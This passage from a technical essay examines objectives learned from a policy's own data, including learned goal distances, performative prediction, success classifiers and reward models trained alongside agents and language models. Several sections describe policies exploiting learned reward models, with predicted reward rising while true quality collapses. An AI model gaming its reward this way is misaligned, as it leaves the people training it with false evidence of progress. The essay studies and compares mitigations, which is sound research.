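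### Labels that contain the learner's own estimates

The lever machine reveals the true payment after every pull. Q-learning, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods, has no such source for most of its labels. It estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. When the action brings a reward r and leads to the state s′, the training label is

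label = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′

where γ is the discount factor. The label contains the learner's own estimate for the next state, a technique known as bootstrapping. If that estimate is wrong, a thousand visits to s can produce a thousand wrong labels.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. The agent starts at the root, goes left or right at each fork, and receives its reward at a leaf. Every episode passes through the root, but only some reach any given leaf. Training on the policy's own visits therefore updates the root, whose labels depend on every estimate below it, more often than each leaf, where the labels are true rewards. Some states in the example also share parameters, as states do in a neural network, so a wrong update to one state's value can spoil another's correct value.

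To test whether this happens in practice, they used small environments where they could compute the true values. They gave the learner every possible transition and varied only the weight of each one, so a lack of exploration could not explain a failure. With bootstrapped labels, the error grew for long periods in the states that the policy visited most. With true labels, frequent visits went together with a falling error until learning converged after about 25 rounds. Training on the latest policy's visits could also settle on values far from the true ones, even though the network could represent the true values. Mixing in older data made this less common, but training was still unstable.

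They also proved that the problem can be severe. In one family of environments with 2^H states, the number of training rounds that Q-learning needs grows at least in proportion to (1/γ)^H, if it finds the right values at all. With γ = 0.9, raising H by ten multiplies this lower bound by about 2.9.

The DisCor method trains a second network to estimate how wrong each label is and gives less weight to transitions with unreliable labels. When one agent learned ten simulated robot tasks together, its success rate with DisCor was 1.5 times that of the same algorithm without the weights. After 500,000 steps, it had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three without the weights.

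Bootstrapping errors don't explain the expanding ε-sphere, because step-count regression doesn't bootstrap. Its labels are recorded step counts, so a trip labeled 28 steps did take 28 steps. Bootstrapping errors do affect distances for the best possible policy, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine learned from a reward of −1 per step. A designer might choose such a distance because its target stays fixed, but would then have to rely on labels that may be wrong.

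### Labels that describe the agent's habits

An accurate step count can still preserve an inefficient habit. Suppose an agent always takes a 40-step detour around a table that it could pass in 10 steps. Its trajectories give the distance as 40, and nothing in them shows that the detour is unnecessary. Discounting still gives an agent with the threshold reward an incentive to find the shorter route, but an agent that learns by copying its own past behaviour has no such incentive.

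In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) studied goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). GCSL treats every trajectory as a correct demonstration of how to reach the places where the agent ended up, and trains the policy to copy it. If the agent sets out for B and ends up at C, the policy is trained to repeat those actions when the goal is C. The actions did reach C, but the policy never learns that they failed to reach B.

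In one experiment, a simulated point agent was biased before training by ten updates that taught it to go right. It was then given goals all over the environment. Agents trained with GCSL, or with a weighted version of it, never escaped the bias. Their rightward trips became successful demonstrations for goals on the right, and the policy learned to make more of those trips.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GCSL-NF, adds negative feedback about the original goal. A second network estimates how close the final state is to that goal. If it estimates that the state is not close, training lowers the estimated chance that the same actions would reach the goal. Agents trained this way recovered almost completely. They also coped best when the experimenters moved all the goals to the opposite room after 20,000 episodes.

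This second network also learns from the agent's own trajectories, so it could in principle share the agent's bias. But its training pairs include states close together in time, states far apart in one trajectory, and states from different trajectories, and even an agent that only goes right produces plenty of pairs of states that are far apart. Contrastive GCRL, an existing method that also uses states from other trajectories as negative examples, recovered too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the network can mistake similar-looking observations in unrelated places for neighbours.

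Outside labels did not always correct the agent's errors. Zhang and colleagues also tested hindsight experience replay, which recomputes rewards as if the agent had been aiming for a place it reached, and gave it an external reward based on straight-line distance. Combined with a Q-learning agent, it failed to overcome the bias. They attribute this to how rarely the agent succeeded. When almost every attempt fails, the reward provides little information about which actions would be better.

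No experiment in the ant maze changes only the policy that generates the distance data, but the same work includes a similar experiment in a four-room environment. Zhang and colleagues trained the closeness network on trajectories from a random policy and from an optimal one. The region that counted as close was smaller for the random policy. The difference was clear when "close" meant up to 25 steps apart, but negligible at 5 steps.

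A random walk on a line suggests a reason. A walker that always goes the same way gets about twice as far as a random one in 5 steps, but five times as far in 25. The experiment supports the claim that a learned neighbourhood depends on the policy's skill. However, it compares two extremes, and its network classifies pairs as near or far instead of predicting step counts. Agents learned equally well with either threshold, so the wider neighbourhood did no visible harm.

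### Can the ε-sphere feed its own growth?

Early stopping could in theory create a loop in which the ε-sphere grows even if the agent isn't getting faster, but Venkattaramanujam and colleagues do not report observing one.

Suppose a trip from a state s to the goal g takes 4 steps half the time and 16 steps the other half, for an average of 10. With ε = 5, s should lie outside the sphere around g. But if episodes end 10 steps after the agent leaves s, only the 4-step trips finish. The learned distance is then 4, and s wrongly counts as the goal. Episodes aimed at g then end at s, so they produce no more trips from s to g and can't correct the error.

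The shorter episodes may distort other distances too. Suppose the agent often passes from a to b on its way to g. Half of the recorded trips from a to b take 3 steps, and the other half take 9 because the agent wanders through s first. The average is 6, so a lies outside the sphere around b. Once s counts as g, the slow trips end at s and never reach b. Only the 3-step trips remain, so a falls inside the sphere around b. The growth of the sphere around g has enlarged the sphere around b, although the agent moves as fast as before.

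The argument assumes that travel times from s to g vary. If every trip took 16 steps, a cutoff at 10 would leave no data, and if every trip took 8, the recorded trips would still average 8. Early in training the times probably vary a lot, because the policy picks its actions partly at random. Different goals can also take the agent along different routes between the same two places. This source of error should shrink as the policy becomes more consistent.

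Trips towards other goals are a more serious objection, because the action distance averages over all of them. An agent heading for a place beyond g may pass through s and g with plenty of time left, and then its trajectory records the 16-step trips as well. Let f be the fraction of passes through s in which the episode is cut after 10 steps, and suppose the rest are long enough for either trip. The average recorded trip is then

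[ 4 + 16 × (1 − f) ] / (2 − f)

| Share of passes cut after 10 steps | Average recorded trip from s to g |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 6 |
| 90% | 5.1 |
| 95% | 4.6 |
| 100% | 4 |

The average drops below 5 only if f exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The ant pursued many different goals, so a share that high seems unlikely for a place in the middle of the maze. It is more plausible deep in a dead end, where few episodes go any further.

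Even above 91%, the error can shrink again. Once s counts as g, episodes aimed at g end there and stop supplying trips between the two. The remaining trips come from episodes for other goals and average 10, so a network fitted to them would put s outside the sphere again. Episodes aimed at g would then continue past s, and their short trips would pull the average below 5, putting s back inside. If the network learns slowly, its estimate would probably hover around 5. The wrong distance persists if no other trips contradict it, or if the episodes for other goals also become too short because their own spheres have grown.

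Two things limit the damage. Cutting episodes short can't lower the average step count below that of the fastest trip in the data, so unless the prediction is wrong, a state still needs at least one trip of fewer than ε steps to count as the goal. Also, because the agent no longer practises the last stretch to that goal, step counts there may stop falling, which would slow the ordinary growth of the sphere.

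### Where repeated retraining settles

A state that keeps moving in and out of the sphere is an example of the general problem of fitting a model to data that depend on the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this problem. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

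Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise while that model is in use. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the old one produced:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(current))

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is tested on the data it produces.

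They show the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts the probability of heads as ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + κθx, so the coin leans partly in the direction of the prediction. (They write ε for κ, which is unrelated to the threshold around a goal.) With μ = 0.2 and κ = 0.2, retraining sets the next θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value μ / (1 − κ) = 0.25.

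The optimal value is μ / (1 − 2κ), or one third. When x is +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83%, while the true probability is 77%. The optimal model still has the lower loss because its stronger predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

A stable distance network would likewise accurately predict the travel times of the policy it helped train, but the ε-sphere might still contain states that the designer wouldn't accept as the goal. Even an optimal network could have this problem, since it could achieve a low loss by leading the agent to make only short, predictable trips. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies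 the other.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

κ < γ / β

In the general theory, κ measures how much the data shift when the parameters change, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have (here it isn't the discount factor). Each retraining multiplies the gap between the current model and the stable one by at most κβ/γ. In the coin example, the gap shrinks to a fifth each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Under similar assumptions, the stable and optimal models are also close together when κ is small, so the distinction matters little if the model only weakly affects its data.

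When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if that number is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The state s in the truncation argument behaves the same way, because a small change in its learned distance adds or removes a whole set of trips. The ε-sphere can cause an even larger jump when it grows to include the start state, since episodes for that goal then yield no trips.

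The theorem doesn't directly cover the ant's distance network, because a neural network's loss generally lacks the minimum curvature that the proof requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its parameters, and studies how retraining can find a stable classifier.

Learning a distance this way also violates Perdomo and colleagues' more basic assumption that the same model always produces the same data. With the same distance network, a novice policy makes slow trips and an expert policy makes fast ones. Training a new policy to completion after every change to the distance would come closer to meeting the assumption, but Venkattaramanujam and colleagues update the distance after each policy update. Their data would keep changing for a while even if the distance had reached its final form.

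### Compounding error and the Echo Trap

Agents that imitate an expert are prone to compounding error. A network trained to steer from recordings of a good driver drifts slightly off the driver's line, reaches a position the recordings don't cover, and drifts further. The mistakes build up within one episode, while the training data and labels stay the same. Collecting data from the learner's own driving helps if the expert supplies the correct action for each new position. A distance network trained on the agent's own trips has no expert to point out that the agent stopped too early.

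The "Echo Trap" is a failure in language models trained by reinforcement learning over several rounds of interaction. *RAGEN* (2025) describes agents that overfit to reasoning patterns that happened to earn a reward. Rewards stop varying between attempts, the policy's entropy falls, and training updates spike in size. *Escaping the Echo Trap*, by Du, Xue and colleagues, applies the term to models that review their own answers. These models repeat earlier reflections because doing so preserves their reward, and then stop trying new strategies. Du and colleagues attribute this to imprecise credit assignment, meaning that training rewards the wrong parts of the output.

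The collapse can be hard to spot. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that the reasoning text may still vary between attempts after it has lost most of its connection to the input. In an Echo Trap, as with the agent that pulls lever A forever, the policy stops producing the data it would need to improve. But an Echo Trap can occur under a fixed reward rule, so this kind of collapse is not evidence that a learned objective has drifted.

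## Reward models trained on the current policy's outputs

Human judgements come from outside the training loop, unlike the step counts that train a distance network. If a reward model predicts a high reward for useless behaviour, a person who sees that behaviour can rate it lower. But people can judge only the behaviour they see, and in most systems the current policy produces it.

### Fitting and refreshing a reward model

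Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a policy and a reward model side by side. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, the reward model scores each step, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its total score.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's trajectories. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or skips the pair because they can't be compared.
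3. The program adds each answer to a database and fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

The reward model never sees a correct reward, only choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's prediction is

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

When R₁ exceeds R₂ by 2, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual answer. It is 0.13 if the person picks clip 1 and 2.1 if the person picks clip 2, so surprising answers change the model most. People sometimes make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the difference in reward.

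The prediction depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂, so adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes no prediction for clips of equal length. The program therefore normalizes the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy uses them.

The first comparisons show the behavior of an untrained policy. In the Atari games, the reward model trained on them for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, because a policy that follows an untrained reward model might learn bad habits that it can't undo. The rate of new comparisons then fell during training, halving each time the number of steps doubled. Each doubling of the training time therefore adds roughly the same number of comparisons, spread over twice as much new experience as in the previous doubling.

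### Frozen reward models in the early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the reward model needs new comparisons throughout training by collecting them all at the start in one set of runs. A program that knew the true reward answered 700 questions for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. The resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They explain that the policy moves on to states that the early comparisons don't cover, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, which may be why the reward model didn't capture the value of scoring.

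A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze a reward model at the end of training instead. Their agents learned nine Atari games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. The agents had no access to the game score, so it could serve as an independent measure. The researchers then used the frozen reward model from each game's best run to train a new agent from scratch.

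The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished model should make the game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces the training curves, which show the predicted return rising while the game score collapses. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and nobody was still labelling clips, which could have corrected the model.

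Staleness doesn't fully explain this result. The frozen model had learned from comparisons at every stage of the first agent's training, including its best play. It was probably accurate along the first agent's path, but the second agent took a different one. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the model was frozen. When they kept updating it, the score still dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but the drops were temporary. Once the agent used an exploit often enough for it to appear in the clips, the annotator could mark it down.

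These experiments concern reward exploitation in general. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training a language model against a fixed reward model almost always raises the reward model's score, but true performance improves only for a while and then often declines. The ε-sphere in the ant maze grows for the opposite reason, because the distance network keeps training on the current policy's data.

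### What recent clips cannot teach

Constantly updating the reward model is also risky if the newest clips replace the old ones. Leike and colleagues argue that a reward model should be accurate even in states the agent has never visited, because it has to steer the agent towards good outcomes and away from bad ones before either has occurred. The formula for fitting the model shows why comparisons of the current policy's clips are a poor source of information about those states.

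Take a walking robot and a very simple reward model, which multiplies the robot's speed by a weight v and its time upright by a weight u. The prediction for a pair of clips depends on

v × (difference in speed) + u × (difference in time upright)

Early in training the robot often falls, people prefer the clips in which it stays up, and u becomes positive. Later the robot is upright in every clip, so the second difference is always zero and the new comparisons contain no information about u. Christiano and colleagues also use regularization, a penalty on large weights that prevents the model from fitting noise. If the model trained only on recent clips, this penalty would shrink u a little in every round, and the model would eventually stop rewarding the robot for standing.

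If falling forward raised the robot's speed, the robot might start to fall again. The next comparisons would include falls, and u would recover. So this error corrects itself as long as people keep labelling, but the robot has to fall for the model to relearn that falling is bad. That is acceptable in a simulator but expensive in a laboratory. A real network doesn't store this knowledge in one weight and may forget it more slowly or less completely.

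Both early projects avoided this problem by keeping every comparison. Labels from early in training, when the robot was still clumsy, stay in the database, including those that rank standing above falling. These reward models are therefore only partly on-policy, since they train on clips from all the earlier policies as well as the current one.

### Four rounds of preference training

Developers of language models usually refresh the reward model in rounds. They sample answers from the latest model, collect preferences between them, fit a new reward model, and train the language model against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds and varied which preferences each new reward model learned from. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

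Their language model had 410 million parameters and their main reward model 70 million. A much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, took the place of the human judges. Its score, the "gold" score, was also the measure of true quality. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, and each new reward model started from the same untrained state. They compared three ways of choosing its data:

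- only the newest round's preferences, which is on-policy training of the objective
- a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data
- everything from all rounds

In these comparisons, the language model also started each round from its original state. Wolf and colleagues tracked how far training then moved it using the KL divergence, which measures how much its answer probabilities differ from the original model's, in units called nats.

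After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at that distance, whichever data the reward model was trained on. Training on all the data gave the best gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone.

The last two conditions use the same amount of data and differ only in its age. The small gap between them suggests that training on recent outputs did not cause serious forgetting, since the mixed sample should otherwise have won easily. Most of the advantage of keeping everything therefore seems to come from having about four times as much data by the last round. The test was also fairly demanding, because the newest preferences compare answers from a language model at the end of its training, while the new reward model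 is used to train a fresh copy that starts with quite different answers. However, the newest-data condition had only four runs where the others had eight, four rounds may be too few for forgetting to build up, and the models are tiny by current standards.

The language model that each round started from mattered more. When each round continued from the previous round's model instead of the original, the model exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When each round started from the original model, with the same mixed sample of preferences, the gold score improved from round to round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, because after so much training the policy's answers varied too little for it to find better ones. A corrected reward model can give bad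 answers lower scores, but it can't reward better answers until the policy produces them.

Repeated rounds reduced exploitation but did not end it. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and the predicted scores still diverged from the gold scores when the policy had moved far from the original model.

### Updating the reward model at every step

If researchers update the reward model in rounds, the language model can exploit it for thousands of steps between updates. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both models at every training step. It uses mathematics problems with reference answers. The reward model takes the question, the reference answer and the language model's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

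Math-Verify, a program that compares final answers according to fixed rules, supplies labels from outside the training loop. On a benchmark of 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct (96% precision), but it accepted only 63% of all correct solutions, often because it couldn't parse the answer's format. Hong and colleagues therefore use it only to find correct examples. For each question, they draw one accepted solution from the language model's own attempts. A second language model rewrites that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

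They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. For Llama, the average accuracy was

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 42.7% |

Qwen also got much worse with the frozen reward model. Its accuracy on one set of school problems fell from 74% to 31%. (The paper's reported average for Qwen with the frozen model is 38.91%, but the five scores listed average 29.17%.) The predicted reward rose to nearly 1 as accuracy fell, but stayed around 0.5 with the updated reward model.

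Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but so did using Math-Verify alone, and the updated model scored only about half a point higher. The result shows that a learned reward can safely be updated on the policy's outputs when something reliable labels them, but not that it is better than the rule that supervises it.

In the Atari experiments, annotators saw the exploit itself and marked it down. Here the wrong solutions are altered versions of correct ones, so the reward model may never train on the exploit the language model has found. The correction still works, perhaps because frequent changes to the reward model make any single exploit unreliable, or because learning to distinguish correct solutions from nearly correct ones makes the reward model harder to fool in general. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

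Hong and colleagues also tested the reward model on a fixed benchmark throughout training, and its accuracy stayed near 89.7%. This is evidence against forgetting, but weaker evidence that the reward model was safe from exploitation, because the language model exploited a frozen reward model that scored 89.4% on the same benchmark. A fixed set of solutions contains few of the strange ones that an optimised policy produces.

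### Critics that fall behind

A critic in this context is a model that writes comments on an agent's attempt, which the agent then uses to try again. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, published in January 2026, argue that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the agent's mistakes change. Their method, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the agent and rewards it for comments that lead to better second attempts. If an external scorer gives the first attempt a and the second b, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns

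reward = ln [ (1.1 − a) / (1.1 − b) ]

An improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 is worth more than five times as much as one from 0.1 to 0.15, which encourages the critic to look for the small faults that remain in a good attempt.

To see whether the agent's mistakes change during training, Li and colleagues divided training into early, middle and late phases, took three neighbouring versions of the agent from each, and ran them all on the same test tasks. Another language model wrote a short diagnosis of every failure. Li and colleagues converted the diagnoses into lists of numbers and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. In online shopping and web search, the early and late failures clustered in different places. In household tasks and simulated science experiments, the failures were more spread out and overlapped, though the densest areas still moved.

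The plots don't quantify the shift, and distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are hard to interpret. Part of the shift could also simply come from a change in which tasks the agent fails. An agent that has learned the easy tasks fails only on the hard ones, so the mix of diagnoses would change even if it failed at each hard task in the same way as before. Comparing only the tasks that the agent failed in every phase would rule this out.

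They then trained agents with a frozen critic. The scores for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of their two models, were

| Tasks | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Web search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

On two of the four sets, the frozen critic was worse than no critic. With the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, this happened only in the science experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent follows outdated advice too closely. But the frozen critic seems never to have trained on these tasks, so it may have failed for lack of training rather than because it was out of date. A critic that trained with an early agent and was then frozen would have been a better comparison. The training curves offer some support for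 the outdated-advice explanation, since in online shopping the frozen critic looked strong at first and fell behind later.

The external scorer provides all the rewards, so the critic is not a learned objective. The experiment shows that a model may need to be updated as the policy changes to remain useful to it, but a stale critic can't make failures count as successes.

### Success classifiers that treat the policy's states as failures

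A success classifier needs examples of both success and failure, and the policy supplies plenty of failures. Fu, Singh and colleagues introduced VICE, a classifier method that uses these failures, in 2018, and Hartikainen and colleagues used it as a comparison. The user provides examples of the finished job, the program labels the states that the policy visits as failures, and the classifier's estimate of success determines the reward. If the policy finds a state that the classifier overrates, that state enters the training data as a failure and its reward drops. Generative adversarial imitation learning uses the same idea, with an expert's demonstrations in place of the success examples.

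This protects against exploits, but it also punishes real success. Let p be the share of a given state among the success examples and q its share among the policy's states. If each training batch contains equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier gives the state

D = p / (p + q)

For a state that makes up 20% of the examples, the output falls as the policy visits it more:

| Share of the policy's states | Classifier's output |
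|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 |

The state is as good as ever. Its label has become unreliable because the policy now reaches it.

This is the reverse of the expanding ε-sphere. In the ant maze, a better policy makes a fixed threshold easier to pass, but here it makes the threshold impossible to pass. If the classifier gives every successful state the same output, and a fraction f of the policy's states are successes, that output is 1 / (1 + f). If the designer counts the goal as reached when the output exceeds 0.8, every success passes at first, but none do once f exceeds a quarter.

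The damage is usually milder when the output serves directly as a reward. Under the same assumption, the output at the goal can't fall below one half, because f can't exceed 1. States that never appear among the examples get 0, so the policy still earns more at the goal than elsewhere. The reward at the goal also falls further the longer the agent stays there. If episodes end at the goal after about 50 steps, only one state in 50 is a success and the output stays at 0.98. If a robot hand turns a valve and then holds it in place for half the episode, the output falls to 0.67.

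A small set of examples makes the problem worse. With 20 pictures of a finished job, a flexible network can memorise the pictures instead of learning what they have in common. A new success, perhaps with the robot's arm at another angle, then resembles the policy's other states more than it resembles the 20 pictures. The network's output for that success can fall towards 0, and the lower limit of one half no longer applies. The policy learns to avoid this correct result, but the old failure labels remain if the program stores them.

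Fu and colleagues partly allow for the fading by including the policy's own action probabilities in the classifier's formula. The estimate of success can then, in principle, stay high while the classifier's output falls to one half. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh and colleagues, 2019) extends VICE and slows the fading by drawing the failures from a store of old and new experience. If 40% of the latest policy's states are successes but only 10% of the stored ones are, the classifier's output is 0.91 instead of 0.71.

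Their method also shows the user some of the robot's states during training and asks whether they count as success, and the answers directly correct wrong labels. However, it selects states that the classifier already rates highly. This is a good way to catch false successes, which attract the agent anyway, but a true success that the classifier rates near 0 is unlikely to be shown to the user for correction.

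### Goal proximity and jointly learned goal rewards

A 2021 method by Lee, Szot and colleagues combines a learned distance measure with this kind of labelling. A network estimates goal proximity, which is 1 at the end of an expert's demonstration and is multiplied by a constant factor for each step before that. With a factor of 0.95, a state 20 steps from the end has a proximity of 0.36. The network is trained to output 0 for states from the agent's own episodes. The agent's reward is the increase in estimated proximity from one step to the next.

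As the agent comes to resemble the expert, the same states appear in both sets of data, with positive targets in the expert's and zeros in the agent's. If these states are equally common in both, a network trained on squared error learns the average, so the estimate for the state 20 steps away drops from 0.36 to 0.18 and the estimate for the goal drops from 1 to 0.5. The agent still gets more reward by moving towards the goal, but the reward for progress is half as large. If the agent reaches the goal by a route the expert never took, the states along that route have only zeros as targets, so the agent gets no reward for progress along it.

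Lee and colleagues train several such networks and subtract a penalty where their estimates differ. Strouse and colleagues instead use disagreement as a bonus that sends the agent into unfamiliar places. The penalty defends against exploitation by keeping the agent away from states where one network's estimate happens to be too high. It does little about fading, because networks trained on the same successes labelled 0 will all make the same error.

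*Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley et al., 2018) uses neither an expert nor success examples. The agent receives an image of a goal and acts for a fixed time. A second network then compares the final image with the goal and several decoys, which are other images from the agent's experience, and learns to identify which one the agent was pursuing. The agent's reward is the similarity this network measures between the final image and the goal. The policy and the reward improve together, because as the agent approaches its goals more reliably, they become easier to identify, and the network gets better at judging how close the agent came.

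Here the label records which goal the program chose, not whether the agent reached it. The network only has to distinguish that goal from the decoys. When the goal and decoys are far apart, an agent that stops a metre short can be as easy to match with its goal as one that arrives exactly. Closer decoys would force the network to make finer distinctions, but only if the agent is precise enough that its final position shows which of two neighbouring goals it had.

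Because the learned reward depends on the agent's skill, it can also leave out parts of a goal. Warde-Farley and colleagues present it as an advantage that the reward reflects the aspects of the environment that the agent can control and ignores the rest, such as a changing background. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to push a block leaves it in positions unrelated to the goal image. The block's position then carries no information about the goal, so the network doesn't learn to use it. The agent can get a high reward with the block in the wrong place and has little incentive to learn to push it. If the agent does learn, perhaps by accident, the position becomes informative and the reward starts to depend on it. The set of states that count as the goal would then shrink as the agent improves, because the reward can require only what the agent already sometimes does.

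## Why the drift is hard to see during training

During training, experimenters usually track how well the learned objective fits its data, how often the agent succeeds and how much reward it collects. All three can improve while the ε-sphere grows, because they depend on the policy and the distance, which are both changing.

### Loss, success and reward on the line

Suppose the goal in the row of cells is 40 cells from the start and an episode can last 500 steps. The agent steps towards the goal with probability p, and ε is 20 as before. The agent stops at the first cell that counts as the goal, which is 3 cells short of the real goal at p = 0.6, 9 cells short at p = 0.75 and 19 cells short at p = 1.

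Even a perfect distance network has some loss, because trips of the same length in cells take different numbers of steps. For a trip of n cells, the smallest possible average loss is the variance of the step count:

variance = n × 4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)³

For 3-cell trips this comes to 360 at p = 0.6, 18 at p = 0.75 and 0 at p = 1. The loss falls because the agent moves more consistently, regardless of how the size of the sphere changes. Testing the network on episodes it hasn't trained on would give the same impression, since those episodes also come from the current policy.

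The errors give one clue to the drift. A network that learns slowly lags behind an agent that is getting faster, so its predictions for new trips are too high on average. Squaring the errors hides this bias, but averaging them with their signs shows that distances are shrinking. The bias disappears once the network catches up, so it indicates how fast the distance is changing but not how much it has already changed.

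Another common check compares the objective's training data with the policy's behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) estimates the KL divergence between the states and actions in a reward model's training data and those that the resulting policy produces. A large divergence suggests that the policy has moved to states and actions that are rare in the training data. When the objective is trained on-policy, the divergence should stay low because both datasets come from nearly the same policy.

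Success and reward on the line look like this:

| p | End of the episode | Reported success | Average steps | Average discounted reward | Discounted reward if the test stayed at 3 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 cells short | over 99% | 185 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 9 cells short | over 99% | 62 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 19 cells short | 100% | 21 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Reported success barely changes. The discounted reward rises because the agent walks faster and doesn't have to walk as far. Most of the rise is genuine, since the reward would have reached 0.69 with a fixed test. But an experimenter who sees only the final 0.81 can't tell how much of the rise comes from the easier test.

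Other training faults are easier to spot. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists several that make the training reward rise while results on a held-out test fall, including a mismatch between the prompt formats in training and testing. This symptom appears only if the held-out test is independent of the fault. On the line, an experimenter could hold back some goals and test the agent on those. But if the experimenter uses the learned distance to judge whether the agent has arrived, the agent will also stop up to 19 cells short of the new goals and pass.

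### How a goal curriculum can hide the problem

A curriculum makes the success rate even less informative. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* estimates each goal's success rate from the previous round of attempts, and in all its experiments it selects goals with a rate between 10% and 90%. The average over those goals also lies between those limits, whatever the agent's skill. When some goals become too easy, the curriculum replaces them with harder ones, and the average moves back towards the middle. If the goals became easier because the ε-sphere expanded, the curriculum would still seem to be working normally.

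Goals may also leave the curriculum before the agent has reached them. This is inferred from the algorithm, since the published experiments don't report how close the agent had come to each goal when it was dropped. If the learned distance decides what counts as success, a goal can pass the 90% limit even if every recent attempt ended 9 cells away. It then becomes a negative example for the network that proposes goals, which learns to propose fewer like it. The program also mixes in a sample of old goals to prevent forgetting, so some dropped goals may come back. The agent then gets more practice on them, but its attempts still count as successes because the same learned distance scores them.

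Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also propose a simpler way to find new goals, which a large sphere could distort too. After a success, the agent takes random actions, and the states it passes through become candidates for new goals. If the episode ended 19 cells short of its goal, the candidates would lie around that stopping point, in territory the agent has already crossed. The program keeps 500 goals and replaces 30 per round, so poor candidates would take about 17 rounds to fill the list. In the published comparison, this method did about as well as the original goal generator, but that comparison used straight-line distance, so it doesn't show what happens when the sphere grows.

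Other curricula would react differently to drift. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a curriculum in which a network predicts each goal's success rate from logged outcomes. If a learned distance had been used to judge these outcomes, the network could also mark untried goals as mastered because they resemble goals with false successes. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* instead picks the goals that are farthest from the start according to the learned distance. If every distance shrinks by the same factor, the farthest goals are still the farthest, so this choice should be less sensitive to drift.

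In the ant maze, coverage was similar with learned and straight-line distance, which suggests that dropping goals early did little harm there, if it happened at all. This is plausible in a corridor, where an agent that keeps pursuing distant goals passes the nearer ones on the way.

### When the learned distance is also the final judge

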